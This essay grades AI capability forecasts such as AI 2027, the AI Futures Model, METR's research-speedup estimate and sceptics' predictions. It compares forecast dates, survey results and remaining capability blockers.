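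In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that research was going 1.7x faster, a level *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Progress on this measure had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, or about 1.3x the predicted pace, so the grade for AI's help with research rose from one of the worst to one of the best in nine months. Some of that change may come from better evidence, because METR had data that the group lacked in February. The new grade also covers only one company and depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

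### A bad miss for the AI Futures Model

The group had published its latest model-based forecasts less than three months earlier. With Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November 2026. If 1.7x is right, that forecast gets a Brier penalty of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2. A 50% forecast would have received penalties of 0.25 and 0.69.

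The score is a little unfair, because Lifland and colleagues chose the 1.7x threshold after seeing METR's estimate. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one result in 25 falls in the top 4% of their distribution. METR's estimate could also be too high. If a judge is only 60% confident that the true speedup is at least 1.7x, the expected Brier penalty is 0.55 for a forecast of 4%, but 0.33 for a forecast of 30%. The model still did badly, and over a period too short for distant uncertainties to explain the error.

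Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's settings and structure but reached no strong conclusions. They do infer that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) must recently have added more to research speed than earlier points did. Another clue is that the December model, set out in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), assumed AI would speed up research less before full coding automation than the older model had predicted. METR's result goes against that assumption in particular, since no company is known to have an Automated Coder yet.

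The result surprised METR's own staff as well as the group. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x alongside Claude Opus 5.5, so the result should have been less surprising by November than it would have been in August.

### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table lists each milestone separately because dates for different milestones can't be compared directly.

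| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, now defined as TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | January 2026 | end of 2030 | about the start of 2035 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
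| | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates came more from changes to the model than from news about AI, but news played a larger part in the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project said coding agents had improved faster than it expected, and time horizons were growing faster on METR's enlarged task set than on the old one. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which moves his forecast about six months earlier still.

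The group had other reasons too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies also kept saying, in private and in public, that AI would soon automate their work. The group gave these statements only a little weight because many other researchers disagree.

By November, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was likely in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was their most important evidence, and they checked several ways of estimating a date from it and related data.

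| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speedup of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

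The first and last rows give the earliest dates partly because they come from closely related models. The last method also relies on simulations that had very low probability in the model, so its date depends on unusual combinations of settings. Lifland and colleagues got a later date when they also required the speedup to have been 1.2x in May. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the excess over 1x doubled about every 3.3 months.

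Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data could affect several of them at once. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste leaves out any further acceleration from automation, so the date it predicts could be too late.

Other forecasters are more cautious. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites forecasts of AGI from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gives about a 28% chance by 2030, and Metaculus, which gives 25% by 2029. Those forecasts use different definitions and predate METR's report.

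### What the critics say

Naam compares the predicted time horizons with AI companies' own work. At 80% success, the horizon implied by ECI scores is 33 times as long as the one Naam estimates for OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a gap and that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At four months each, those would still take 28 months, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

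An earlier comparison found a much smaller gap. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, with no sign of rapid change. That comparison used horizons at 50% success and predates the data that Naam used. Witkin objects to the benchmark itself, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

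Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI, but if AI's share was well below METR's guess, the AI Futures Model's forecast error would be smaller.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) criticises how *AI 2027* forecasts the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *AI 2027* gave a 15% chance that the coder would already be a SAR or very close to one, a 25% chance that the step would take two years of work at human speed, and a 60% chance that it would take five. That averages 3.5 years, which *AI 2027* then shortened because the AI coders would speed up the work. Lunt asks why the step should take five years rather than a month or a thousand years, and argues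 that the calculation makes guesses look like research.

The grades so far don't resolve this objection. As a reader of Second Thoughts pointed out, *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden break, and getting the ordinary part right doesn't show that the break will come. METR's result is the best evidence so far about the break, because it concerns AI's effect on research, but it is only weak evidence of what would happen after AI could do all the research itself.

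### A survey and two kinds of panel

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were as follows.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
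|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
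| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the software score to about 72% and the mathematics score to 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents saw higher starting scores than the table lists.

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The worst was for Cybench, where respondents misjudged what AI could do and some also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of results gives little reason to favor either view.

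The revenue forecast was too low, partly because its starting point was too low but more because revenue grew faster than expected. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from autonomous AI, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but the low forecast for biological and similar risks fits a study Epoch AI mentions, in which biology experts and superforecasters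 (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) both drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biological work.

Another expert panel's forecasts are not due until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts that by then AI will use 7% of American electricity, up from 1%, and assist with 18% of work hours, up from 2% (Taylor, 2025, *2025 in AI predictions*).

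Taylor also graded 12 public predictions about 2025. Ten were false or mostly false, one was partly right and one was correct. Nine of the ten failures expected too much from AI. People who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year, so this doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic. One of the failed predictions gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after the deadline. The forecast still failed, but it was much more wrong about the date than about what AI would be able to do.

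### Other dated forecasts

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. *AI 2027* presents it as a forecasting success for anticipating step-by-step reasoning in models, $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports, all before ChatGPT existed. Other predictions were wrong; Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for instance, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he predicted. Successes picked by the forecaster are weaker evidence than a grade for every prediction, but these were specific claims made years in advance.

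In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing five of the tasks and a 20% chance of doing five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her grades for the predictions as of 13 August, which two AI models helped to work out.

| Area | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
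|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
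| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

The last entry is doubtful because several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain its proofs well enough to write the paper alone. The proofs have become far more impressive since August, but that doesn't show whether AI can write the paper. Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. But the ten probabilities imply that AI would do about five of the tasks by the end of the year, and it had clearly or arguably done four by mid-August, so the probabilities may turn out to be quite well calibrated.

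Cotra's January forecast for software was clearly too low. Cotra noted in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks three of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Spending on computing infrastructure had grown faster than he predicted. Revenue was behind, at $60 billion a year on the most generous estimate in March 2026, compared with the roughly $100 billion he had forecast. His central claim, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, was still open.

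Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" isn't due until July 2027 under the test Redwood Research proposed. But one checkpoint has already come due, a fivefold speedup of research engineers by September 2026. METR's October estimate implies a nearly sixfold speedup under the assumptions used earlier, which would put the forecast on track, though direct estimates from the spring were much lower.

### Grading the sceptics

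In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus claims 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 were correct. If high confidence means 90%, a calibrated forecaster would expect to get about 15 right, so this is a good result, though Marcus graded the predictions himself. Taylor independently confirms one of the 17, that no AI would complete more than four of the ten tasks Marcus had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

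Marcus and Brundage have also bet on those tasks. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least 91%. A failure would be strong evidence against a forecast that confident, but only weak evidence against a forecast of 50%.

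Marcus's broader claims look less secure. At the end of 2025 he wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell steeply in 2026, and Anthropic's progress sped up. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2027 and before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, citing Kokotajlo's move to later dates as support. Marcus's prediction has not failed, but Kokotajlo has since reversed that delay, so Marcus can no longer cite it.

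Lunt made a long list of predictions for the end of 2027, and two already look wrong. Lunt predicted that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but a research system has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Lunt also predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully improving itself. If METR is even roughly right, AI already contributes a great deal to its own development, though people still direct the work. The predictions about humanoid robots, self-driving cars and good books are not due for another year.

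Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued in more detail that larger base models would bring only subtle improvements and that reasoning training would not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. Ruthenis expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic, as the best score by then was about 41%. Ruthenis also thought that longer reasoning probably wouldn't solve mathematics, but warned that if it did, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. This proved too pessimistic about mathematics a year later. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but it has gone far enough to make that warning important.

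The claim about base models looked correct until the same fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The claim about generalisation has partly held. AI is still weakest at work that needs judgement, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where many projects are hard to check automatically.

Luu examined the record of Ed Zitron, a popular critic of the AI industry. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also claimed in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu found that Zitron's predictions failed and that his arguments were also flawed, because they used weak evidence, such as an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic, to predict the decline of whole companies.

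### Which blockers have fallen?

The next table applies the same standard to the blockers from earlier sections. "Fallen" means AI can now do the work that forecasters said it couldn't, even if it uses a workaround.

| Blocker | State in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games | Fallen | ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months |
| Hard mathematics | Fallen | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
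| Very large codebases | Fallen where good tests exist | AI moved a 500,000-line program to another language |
| Reliability | Smaller, but still there | The 80% time horizon grew sixteenfold in little over a year, but is only minutes long on companies' own work |
| Vague goals and judgement | Still there | No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task |
| Learning on the job | Still there, with partial workarounds | AI can use notes and long contexts, but there is little evidence of steady improvement over months |
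| Physical and spatial understanding | Still there | GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on everyday visual questions, against 94.9% for people |
| Money, electricity and chips | Not yet due | Todd expected these limits to slow growth between 2028 and 2032 |

Progress on video games shows how quickly a blocker can disappear. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not far from what a ten-year-old would need.

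The three blockers that AI has overcome all involve work with a clear test of success. Lunt and Ruthenis therefore described AI's weaknesses better than they predicted what AI could achieve despite them. But the remaining blockers may not delay every milestone. A SAR, for example, may not need much physical understanding.

### Wrong speed or wrong mechanism?

A forecaster who has the right mechanism but the wrong speed can fix the forecast by changing a number. The clearest example is Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast based on the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was right to expect progress to come from growing effective compute, and roughly right about spending and the price of computation. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the rate in later data was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7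 times as efficient at the lower rate and 243 times at the higher one.

The error came largely from one paper, which measured how much the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least-researched input. The forecast centred on about 2050 now looks much too late, though nobody can measure the error until human-level AI arrives.

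Greenblatt underestimated AI's advantage on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected its 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on these tasks as on METR's. It now seems to be about 20 times as long, and he thinks more than 100 times is plausible. Speeding up the old forecast wouldn't correct the size of this gap, and forecasting faster progress on all software work would overestimate AI on tasks that are hard to check.

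The AI Futures Model's miss could be either kind of error. If AI's research taste is improving faster than the group assumed, a new growth rate would fix the model. If AI helps in ways the model leaves out, changing the growth rate could match METR's 1.7x and still give the wrong date for a SAR.
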